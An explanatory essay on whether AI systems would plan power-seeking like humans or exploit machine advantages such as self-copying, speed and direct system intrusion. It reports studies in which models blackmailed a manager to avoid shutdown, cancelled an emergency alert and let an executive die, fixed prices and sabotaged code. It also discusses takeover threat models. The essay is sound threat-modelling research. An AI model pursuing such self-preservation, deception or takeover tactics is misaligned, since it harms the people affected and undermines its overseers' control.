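# Would an AI that learned politics from human history plan like a human? Human playbooks and the real advantages of AI systems

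## What a human playbook is, and where an AI system's advantages lie

An army officer plotting against a government has to recruit other officers one at a time, and any of them may refuse or report the plot. A computer program with access to enough hardware can start a thousand copies of itself in the time the officer needs for one careful conversation. Most of what people know about seizing and keeping power comes from people with the officer's limits, who think slowly, can't be copied, and need others to cooperate.

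A human playbook is a way of gaining or keeping power that people have used and written about, such as coalition-building, blackmail or a coup. A machine advantage is something software can do that people cannot, or can do only with far more time, money or effort. Current AI models learned about power largely from human writing, so they can describe the playbooks well. Researchers disagree about whether the models would also follow them when planning. The answer matters to anyone writing a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, how, and what would stop them.

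An AI system might follow a human pattern and so miss a plan that would serve its goal better (the planner's mistake). A person assessing the danger might assume that the system acts as a human would and so forecast the wrong behaviour (the analyst's mistake).

Many tactics in the human playbooks make sense only given the plotter's limits. A coup needs a coalition because one person cannot hold the airport and the broadcaster on the same night. Plotters keep their circle small because every recruit is a possible informer, and they bargain over posts and money because recruits have aims of their own. Blackmail instead exploits a weakness in the target, the fear of exposure, which is the same whether the blackmailer is a person or a program.

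### How AI models come to know about power

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human-written material. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025 that one model, DeepSeek-V3, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A collection of that size includes histories of revolutions, political memoirs and many thrillers. Some researchers think that models learn human ways of planning at this stage, along with the human characters, or personas, that they learn to simulate.

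Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem many times, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, and training makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. Because the score often depends only on the result, training can favor a method that no person would use. This is why other researchers expect reinforcement learning to move models away from human plans.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. It might run a command, read the output, and choose the next command based on it. Most of the worry about AI systems and power concerns agents, because a model that only answers questions relies on someone else to act on the answers.

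### Machine advantages and what each depends on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The important ones for pursuing power are speed, copying and the exact sharing of information. Direct action on computer systems is also important, though Bostrom's list barely covers it.

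Neurons fire at a peak of about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. An AI system's thinking speed can't be inferred from this ten-million-fold difference, because producing a single token takes a vast number of cycles. Greenblatt guessed that future AI researchers would run at 5 times human speed at any given moment. Speed also depends on the kind of work. By the same interview's figures, a model can in principle read a million tokens in about a minute, because it processes a whole text in parallel, but it writes about 100 tokens a second by default, so writing a million would take nearly three hours. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 was often slower than a person on the same question because it was trained to reason at length before answering.

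Greenblatt multiplied that 5 by three more factors. The first was 3, because AI systems work at all hours, while people work perhaps a third of the time. The second was 2, because a capable model can hand easy parts of a task to a weaker, faster model along with everything it has read so far, which a person cannot do with an assistant. The third was 2 for better coordination, because copies that branch off from the same point start with the same background. The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounded down to 50.

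These are guesses about AI staff doing research inside an AI company, and Greenblatt called the underlying estimates "kind of trashy". Running each copy faster also leaves hardware for fewer copies, so a pool of a million researchers at ordinary speed became 20,000 at 50 times the speed. Even then, Greenblatt's median guess was that research would advance only about 20 times faster than before, partly because experiments have to wait for computing power. A plot would have delays too, since a system that thinks 50 times faster than a general still has to wait for the general to decide.

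AI systems could also have an advantage in numbers, because they can be copied. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, estimated that whoever builds the first human-level AI system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be equal to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, and took his computing figures from a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training a system takes far more computing power than running it.

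The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. If a model needs long reasoning to reach expert quality, each copy uses more hardware and fewer copies can run at once. Greenblatt began from a similar figure, 100 million human-equivalent workers at the end of the 2020s, and cut it to about a million after allowing for long reasoning and for the quality of the very best researchers. Hardware is also limited. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI's total computing power was worth about $500,000 an hour around the end of 2024, so a single task costing $100,000 would have used a fifth of it for an hour. Both estimates describe what a developer could run. A system working against its developer has only the machines it can reach without anyone stopping it, which may be very few.

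Copies of an AI system would also not necessarily be allies. Bostrom described a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the quarrels that slow down human groups. But this definition assumes the common goal, and nothing guarantees that real copies would have one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a February 2025 essay that copies of one model might each want power for themselves, as clones of a psychopathic egoist would. He also noted that people can monitor the messages copies send to one another. Even so, copies of one model are more likely to share long-term goals than unrelated systems are, so an AI system would still have better odds of finding allies than the officer in the opening example.

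Copies of an AI system can share information exactly, so what one copy finds out, the others can have in full. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising their databases so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format, so it would not work between all systems. Copies can easily exchange files and text, but skill is harder to pass on. Greenblatt said in early 2025 that models still learned only shallowly from material given to them during a task.

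To act directly on a computer system, an AI agent needs a network connection and either valid credentials or a software flaw it can exploit. This works only if a computer controls what the agent is after, which is usually true of bank balances and server settings but not of a regiment's loyalty.

Most of these advantages belong to groups of AI systems more than to any single system. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on companies staffed entirely by AI, Dwarkesh Patel argues that most people focus on how smart a single model will be and overlook that digital workers "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved" (distilling means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one). The essay states 25 percent confidence that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Its criticism is easier to accept than its forecast, because programs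 can already run in many places at once.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Economists would decide what an AI system should do by its comparative advantage, not simply by what it does better than people. An actor has a comparative advantage in an activity if doing it means giving up less of its other output than another actor would. It can be better at both of two activities and still have a comparative advantage in only one.

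The numbers in this example are invented. Each party can spend an hour on either persuasive contacts or software intrusions.

| | Contacts in an hour | Intrusions in an hour | Intrusions given up for each contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| AI system | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

The AI system is ten times better than people at persuasion and forty times better at intrusion. If a plan calls for ten persuasive contacts, the AI system could make them in six minutes, but it would give up four intrusions to do so. People would need an hour and would give up one intrusion. Having people do the persuading therefore allows three more intrusions overall, so the AI system's comparative advantage is in intrusion, even though it is also better at persuasion.

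Suppose the goal requires an official's signature on paper, and no intrusion can secure the official's consent. Even if an AI system can carry out forty intrusions an hour, somebody still has to persuade the official. Comparative advantage helps two parties divide work once it is clear what the work is, but it does not determine what the goal requires, and therefore does not determine the plan.

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that an AI system has someone to share the work with and that its time is scarce. An AI system with no human helpers has to do its own persuading. One that can start another copy of itself doesn't have to choose between contacts and intrusions until the hardware runs out, and from then on the main constraint is computing power. So a comparative advantage elsewhere doesn't show that an AI system would avoid persuasion, since with spare hardware it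 might do a great deal of both persuasion and intrusion.

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt argued that AI systems with enough skill in research, including chips and robots, could bypass politics altogether and transform the world "even if they're not that good at playing politics". Patel, the podcast's host, compared them to a visitor who brings steamships and machine guns to the eighteenth century and has little need to charm Parliament. On this view, official approval matters less and less as factories fill with machines that no official understands. But the argument applies to systems that already design chips and run factories, and until AI systems can do that, they still need people to approve the factories.

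### Plans that an AI system never considers

An AI system benefits from a machine advantage only if it thinks to use it. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines two relevant terms. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A planner also has strategic awareness if those models are broad, well informed and sophisticated enough to represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment.

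Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether a system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, fails the test because it models only the game. A system must also use what it knows to choose its own actions, so writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough to pass.

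To pass this test, a system must foresee where a given course of action would lead as well as humans do. It could do so even if every option it considered came from human history. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (July 2024) addresses the separate question of which options a system considers in the first place. The essay argues that an AI system can choose to take over the world only if its search over plans includes a plan for doing so, and that the search can leave such a plan out for two different reasons.

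A system may fail to consider a plan that it would have rejected anyway because the plan is so bad by the system's own standards. Someone sent to fetch a coffee does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and loses nothing by not considering it. A system may also fail to consider a plan that it would have chosen, which is "a mistake by its own lights". Carlsmith compares this system to a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, although the robbery would pay.

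Carlsmith was asking whether an AI system thinks of taking power at all, but the same reasoning applies to its choice of means. Suppose an agent aims to avoid being replaced. It has the credentials to copy itself to another server, but it writes a moving letter to the manager in charge instead. If the agent never thought of copying itself and would have preferred to, it has made the planner's mistake. If it considered copying itself and judged that the company would notice, the letter may be the better plan. If it objects to copying itself without permission, which Carlsmith calls an inhibition, it hasn't made a mistake either. An observer who has only the letter cannot tell these cases apart. Evidence for the planner's mistake therefore has to show which options the agent considered, or what it does once someone points out the alternative.

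Such mistakes are not a reliable protection. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith called it more worrying to rely on an AI system overlooking plans it would like than to rely on it disliking them, because overlooking them would require a superintelligent system to keep making mistakes. He adds that past training can affect which plans a system considers. He also cites a suggestion by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that a system might in some sense be trying not to think of a plan that it would choose if it did think of it. In that case, "mistake" would not be quite the right word.

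### Four combinations of plan and forecast

How an AI system plans and what analysts expect of it can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Analysts expect human-like plans | Analysts expect plans unlike human ones |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system plans like a human | Correct forecast | Forecasting error: defenders prepare for strange methods and miss a bribe |
| The AI system does not plan like a human | Forecasting error, the analyst's mistake: defenders watch for recruits and miss the copies | Correct about the broad type of plan |

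The upper right is as much an error as the analyst's mistake, though it gets less attention. A security team convinced that AI systems are alien may stop checking whether anyone on the staff has received a threatening message. The lower right is less of a success than it looks, because "unlike a human" covers a huge range of behaviour, and an analyst can be right about that and still have no idea what to guard against.

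The table also shows that the planner's mistake rules out the analyst's mistake. A system that makes the planner's mistake is following a human pattern, so it belongs in the upper row, where the analyst who expects human tactics is right. Anyone who argues that AI models are stuck in human habits of thought is therefore also arguing, perhaps without meaning to, for threat models built on human history. But both the planner and the analyst can be right, because a system may follow a human playbook when that is the best plan available.

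A real plan can fit more than one row. An agent might choose blackmail, an old human tactic, and send a different threat to each of a thousand people in the same minute. An analyst who correctly forecast blackmail, but expected it on a human scale, would badly underestimate how many people needed protecting.

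## The view that models inherit human ways of planning

The main reason to expect an AI system to use an old tactic such as blackmail is that it learns from text about people. To predict that text well, a language model has to work out what the people in it want and what they are likely to do about it. Pretraining gives it practice on a huge number of schemers, negotiators and frightened officials. If developers then build an assistant from what the model has learned, the assistant may well plan as people do.

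*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of the idea behind this view. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit earlier writers with the idea. Their theory covers the behaviour of AI assistants in general, so applying it to plans for gaining power takes an extra step.

### From many characters to one assistant

Marks and colleagues illustrate the many personas that a model learns in pretraining with a short story completed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model, the version that exists before any training as an assistant. Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. David writes a lukewarm one, and her chances fade. His plan is a very human one, though it is only office politics. To continue a story like this, the model has to keep track of what David wants, what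 Linda doesn't know, and how a reference can hurt someone.

The developer then shows the model a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and has the model write the Assistant's lines. Post-training, all the training after pretraining, makes those lines more helpful and less harmful. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, so rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. The Assistant's traits, goals and beliefs then largely determine what the AI system does, even in situations its training never covered.

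This view adds the assumption that a character drawn from human writing also brings human ideas about how to deal with a rival or a threat. Marks and colleagues come close to this when they predict that dangerous AI behaviour will look familiar to people and grow out of traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also mention that characters in fiction seldom coordinate with many copies of themselves. An assistant modelled on such characters would therefore have few examples of how to use copying, which is one of the largest advantages machines have.

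### Evidence about character, and how little of it concerns method

Some of the evidence comes from cases where training on one task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Nothing in the code explains this, but a person who slips security flaws into a client's program is more likely than most to be malicious. When the same training examples came with a request for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, presumably because following such a request is weak evidence of a person's character. Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, also thinks the model is most likely playing a role, according to a summary of an interview by Qureshi.

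Models also pick up motives from writing about AI. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, the standard example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as if they had human bodies, which no developer would have wanted.

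Studies of models' internal activity provide stronger evidence, because researchers can change the activity and watch the result. Wang and colleagues found a pattern inside GPT-4o that largely controls the misbehaviour learned from training on bad examples in a narrow area. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. The pattern also becomes active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than patterns formed later, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

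Nearly all of this evidence is about character, such as whether the Assistant is malicious, honest or upset. A model could take its ambition from a human character and still pursue it by starting a thousand copies of itself. The closest thing to evidence about method is a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, which are both old commercial tactics. But price-fixing is profitable for almost any seller with few competitors, so the model may have chosen it because it works rather than because people do it.

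Marks and colleagues also use the theory to explain behaviour that doesn't look human. Models have output the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish can make them answer requests they normally refuse. The paper compares such cases to an author who is drunk or doesn't know enough to write a character well. This comparison is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, but it makes the theory hard to test on plans, because a human-like plan would support the theory and a strange one could be explained as a badly written character.

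### Whether there is anything behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. On one extreme view, the underlying network is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after a monster from horror fiction) that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character to run in a way that serves a goal none of the characters has.

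One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preference was therefore affecting text the model wrote as the user. The character's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have preferences itself. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which explanation is right.

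If the goals belong to the network rather than to the persona it plays, its plans need not be humanlike. *How Persona Training Could Fail* describes a future system that develops its own goals, keeps up its friendly persona only while that is useful, and drops it when keeping it would be too much of a disadvantage. This scenario is hypothetical, but current evidence doesn't rule it out.

The theory may also become less accurate over time. Marks and colleagues didn't notice it getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year. They suggest it could fail for systems trained in settings with no human counterpart, such as operating equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Machine advantages matter most in those same settings, so the case for human-like planning may be weakest there.

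### Would an AI acting out a takeover be any good at it?

People have written a great deal about AI taking over, much of it fiction, and a model might attempt a takeover because that is what AIs usually do in these stories. Some people who discuss AI risk online find this possibility fairly reassuring. They argue that a system imitating the stories would stick to them, so it would not devise new ways to disempower people or use its full ability. They are more afraid of a system that pursues some other goal and works out that power would help achieve it.

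Some evidence suggests that models are poor at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully leading models could role-play characters of different moral standing, and found that the portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. Models had the most trouble with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", which the study attributes to a conflict with safety training.

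But the study measured how well models portray villains, and an agent that does this unconvincingly in a story can still send a damaging email. A system willing to act out a takeover has also presumably lost, or never had, some of the safety training that makes the portrayal unconvincing. More seriously, the argument assumes that a model playing a character won't try hard to achieve the character's goals. If the persona selection model is right, an assistant that fixes a hard software bug does so while playing a character, and a model playing someone who badly wants to win would likewise look for good moves.

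A model might copy the plans of fictional AIs instead of human playbooks. Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, launches a nuclear war without having to persuade a general. A model that copied its plans from science fiction would find examples of direct action on computer systems, even if it found little about working with copies of itself.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how models reason about power when they play human leaders. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash command two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

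On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions, adapted from strategist Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder of 1965, ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear strike. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

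Much of the reasoning would be familiar to students of strategy. The models wrote about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, and they bluffed. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, much as Richard Nixon did with the "madman theory". GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost every open-ended game against the other models. But it won 75 percent of its games with a deadline, after opponents had learned to expect restraint.

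The models were more willing than states have been to use nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, but tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of Payne's games. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed them as instruments, without expressing horror. This attitude may also come from human writing, since Payne points out that Cold War strategists often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The models may have learned the strategists' reasoning but not the fear that restrained leaders.

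No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that had seen a few turns had good reason not to concede, regardless of what it had learned from human history.

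The instructions also gave the models some of the reasoning that Payne then found. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Some scenarios told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again, and the models then reasoned about windows of opportunity. Payne answers the charge of priming by noting that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, whichever side they played. Those differences show that the Cold War setting didn't dictate their choices. But patient escalation, restraint and feigned madness are all human strategies, so the differences don't show that the models would have reasoned this way without the setting.

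### The blackmail study and its cause

Payne's models played heads of government, while the 16 leading models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) played a role closer to their own, as AI agents working for invented companies. Each had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails on its own. In the best-known scenario, an agent learned from the company's email that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

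Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, the 96 percent figure comes from a text-only version of the test, and nobody had told the model to act maliciously. The rates come from one deliberately extreme setting, so they don't show how often such a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

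Anthropic later investigated why its model had done this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in post-training. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so working as an email agent was unfamiliar to the model. They think it fell back on pretraining, read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and continued as an AI character in such a story would.

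Two of their experiments support this. In one, where the agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the name helped the model stay in its safety-trained character. In the other, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants) and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

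Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI behaviour from science fiction. Anthropic's public statements were less careful. In the Ars Technica article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company attributes the behaviour primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The experiments don't establish that this text was the main cause. Training on stories about AI behaving well can improve a model even if stories about evil AI didn't cause its misbehaviour, and training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. Removing the science fiction from pretraining would test the claim more directly, but it would be expensive.

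The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values and post-training a much larger one. It cites Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. This is compatible with the account from Kutasov and colleagues, in which stories shape behaviour only where post-training has left a gap. Such gaps can close. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models still misbehaving in other ways, sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios.

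### What a fair test would offer

Both experiments are weak evidence about planning because the models had few options other than human moves, so their human-like choices reveal little about what they would prefer. Payne's models could choose only from a list of actions one state might take toward another, and because both sides moved at once, thinking faster gave them no advantage. The blackmail scenario gave the agent a compromising secret and email as its main way of acting.

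Models used blackmail when they had a secret to exploit, but another scenario in the blackmail study hints that they were using whatever means were available. In that scenario, the agent could leave an executive to die by cancelling an automated emergency alert, and some models cancelled it. Keavney notes in *Are Misaligned LLMs Acting Out Sci-Fi Stories* that models did try to cause a death to preserve their goals. Unlike blackmail, cancelling an alert is a direct action on a computer system and requires nobody's cooperation.

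Keavney also proposes an experiment to measure how much fiction influences models. Researchers would describe a model's coming replacement in either dramatic or mundane language, and ask for either a story or a realistic prediction. If the dramatic wording produced more misbehaviour even in the realistic predictions, fiction would probably be shaping how models expect an AI to behave. The experiment wouldn't show whether a model prefers human methods when it has others.

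A test of this view needs to give the agent two routes to the same goal. Suppose it has to find which of 500 suppliers has a spare part before a deadline. It can write to them one after another, as an office worker would, or it can start 500 copies of itself and have each contact one supplier. The task should be harmless, rather than an escape attempt, because a model may be inhibited from copying itself without permission. The instructions should describe both tools equally plainly. The researchers should also vary the conditions so that copying is the better choice in some runs and the worse choice in others. They should give people the same tools for comparison. When the agent doesn't copy itself in a run where copying would have been better, they should point this out and let it try again.

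| What the agent does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Uses copies without prompting when that works better | Human plans have no special hold on it |
| Works alone, then uses copies once someone mentions them | Human plans come to mind first |
| Works alone even after hearing that copies would work better | It can't get beyond human plans, or it objects to copying |
| Considers copies and works alone when that is cheaper | It is planning well |

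### Knowing human plans, thinking of them first, and being stuck with them

The claim that models plan like humans may mean that models have learned human plans, that they produce those plans first, or that they can't produce any others. There is strong evidence that models have learned human plans. Payne's models reasoned about deterrence in terms that strategists would recognise, and agents in the blackmail study, without being told to, threatened to reveal an affair. But this only shows that human plans are available to models, which may have others available too.

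The claim that models think of human plans first is plausible but has only indirect support. The persona selection model predicts it, and Kutasov and colleagues found signs that a model falls back on familiar stories in situations its safety training didn't cover. But neither Payne's games nor the blackmail study offered both a human method and a better machine method, so neither could show which a model would think of first. The habit may also matter less as agents do more work on each problem, because an agent with time to draft and compare a hundred plans can start with a human one and settle on something different.

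The evidence is weakest for the claim that models can't get beyond human ideas. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* makes the related argument that language models seem inept at conceptually novel work. Ruthenis maintains this even after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and calls that result conceptually stale. But if familiar concepts were enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, they may well be enough to produce a plan that no human plotter has used.

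A model limited to ideas found in human writing would still have the concepts it needs to exploit its machine advantages, because people have already written about them. Bostrom published his list in 2014, and researchers have since written in detail about AI systems copying themselves to other servers.

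## The view that reward training moves models away from human plans

Reward training could make machine-style plans common even in a model that almost never proposes them at first. On this view, a model starts with human habits from pretraining, and reinforcement learning moves it away from them wherever another method scores better.

### How reward changes the odds of a plan

Developers who train a model on rewards often want to keep it fairly close to the original, partly because a model that changes too much may stop writing sensible language. They can do this by subtracting a penalty for drift. In the standard version, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

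average reward − β × drift

The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number, and a larger β penalizes drift more heavily. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. It is the logarithm of each plan's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over the plans the new model produces. If the model hasn't changed, the drift is zero.

For a given prompt, the best trade-off between reward and drift has an exact solution:

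q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a plan, p(y) is the probability that the original model produces it, q(y) is its probability after training, and r(y) is its reward. The term exp(r(y)/β) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r(y)/β. Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible plans, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The solution follows because, at the best trade-off, adding a little probability to any plan brings the same gain. This happens when the logarithm of q(y)/p(y) equals r(y)/β minus a constant that is the same for every plan.

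*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the persona selection model, training is also evidence about which character the Assistant is. So people who expect human-like plans and people who expect them to fade can accept the same mathematics. They disagree about how strong the evidence is compared with the prior.

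As an invented example, suppose a model has only two plans for a task. Before training, the human-style plan has a probability of 0.9999 and the machine-style plan has a probability of 0.0001. The human-style plan earns a reward of 1 and the machine-style plan earns 3. Dividing the formula for the machine-style plan by the formula for the human-style plan cancels Z, so training multiplies the odds of the machine-style plan by exp(2/β), where 2 is the difference in reward.

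| β | Odds multiplied by | Machine-style plan after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.217 | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.5, the model still behaves almost exactly as it did before, even though the machine-style plan earns three times the reward. At β = 0.2, it chooses the machine-style plan more than twice as often as the human one. A modest change in one training setting can therefore determine whether a model looks stuck in human habits or has mostly dropped them.

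The formula also implies that even a very rare plan needs a surprisingly small reward advantage to catch up. A plan that starts at 1 in 10,000 becomes as likely as the human plans once its advantage reaches about 9.2 times β. A plan that starts at 1 in a million, a hundred times rarer, needs about 13.8 times β, which is only 50% more. This is the strongest part of the case, because it means that the original model's heavy bias towards human plans need not last.

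According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches zero, the new model concentrates on the highest-scoring plans that the original model could produce. A plan to which the original model gave zero probability stays at zero. Language models usually give every possible next word some chance, so few plans are impossible, but the probability of a long sequence of words can be extremely small.

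The example assumes that the machine-style plan scores better. If the task were to win over a committee and the human-style plan had the reward of 3, the same training would make the machine-style plan even rarer. Under the formula, training moves a model towards whatever scores well, so it moves the model away from human plans only on tasks where those plans score worse.

### Finding a plan that appears once in 10,000 attempts

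The formula gives the end point of perfect training. In real training, the model learns only from the attempts it makes. The machine-style plan in the example has about a 1 percent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred attempts, about a 10 percent chance in a thousand, and about a 50 percent chance in 6,900.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model can't learn a plan from reward training if the plan never appears in its attempts. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and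 the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem.

If a hundred attempts all follow the human-style plan and score 1, their advantages are also zero, so training doesn't push the model toward a better plan. But if just one of the hundred happens to follow the machine-style plan and scores 3, its advantage is about 10, while each of the others gets about −0.1. Training then strongly reinforces the machine-style plan, which appears more often in later attempts and is reinforced again.

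A habit that helps on many kinds of task has more chances to appear and be rewarded during training. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, in which an AI system reasons about what will earn reward. In the model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over, but it still does with enough variety. A general habit of asking whether copies could do a job faster might spread in the same way, although the model doesn't cover that case.

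Other work gives more weight to a model's behavior before reward training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which a model's frequent behaviors have a head start in training. Human habits might also survive by association. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany high reward, even though the reward doesn't depend on the trait. For example, a model whose successful attempts all begin by drafting a polite email may keep drafting polite emails, whether or not they helped.

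### Whether reward training creates new strategies

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often. They usually test this on mathematics problems, by comparing a trained model with the base model it started from. Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt is right. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is right, so a high k also captures what a model can do only rarely.

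Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt, but that the base model overtook the trained one when each had hundreds of attempts. The base model could also solve almost every problem the trained model could. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, problems that only the trained model solved made up 0 to 1 percent of the total. In contrast, the ProRL paper reported that training for long enough does expand the set of problems a model can solve.

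In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) re-examined the question with 20 released models, including ProRL v2. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing the answer within the length limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. The third part, which Yang calls reach, never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, about five (3.5 percent) held up on closer checking. On the main measure, ProRL v2's entire gain in physics came from finishing within the length limit.

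*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers narrower evidence for the same point, concluding that such training changes a model's final answers without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this view. Training had raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the untrained base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred next word wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers recovered none of it. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 percent.

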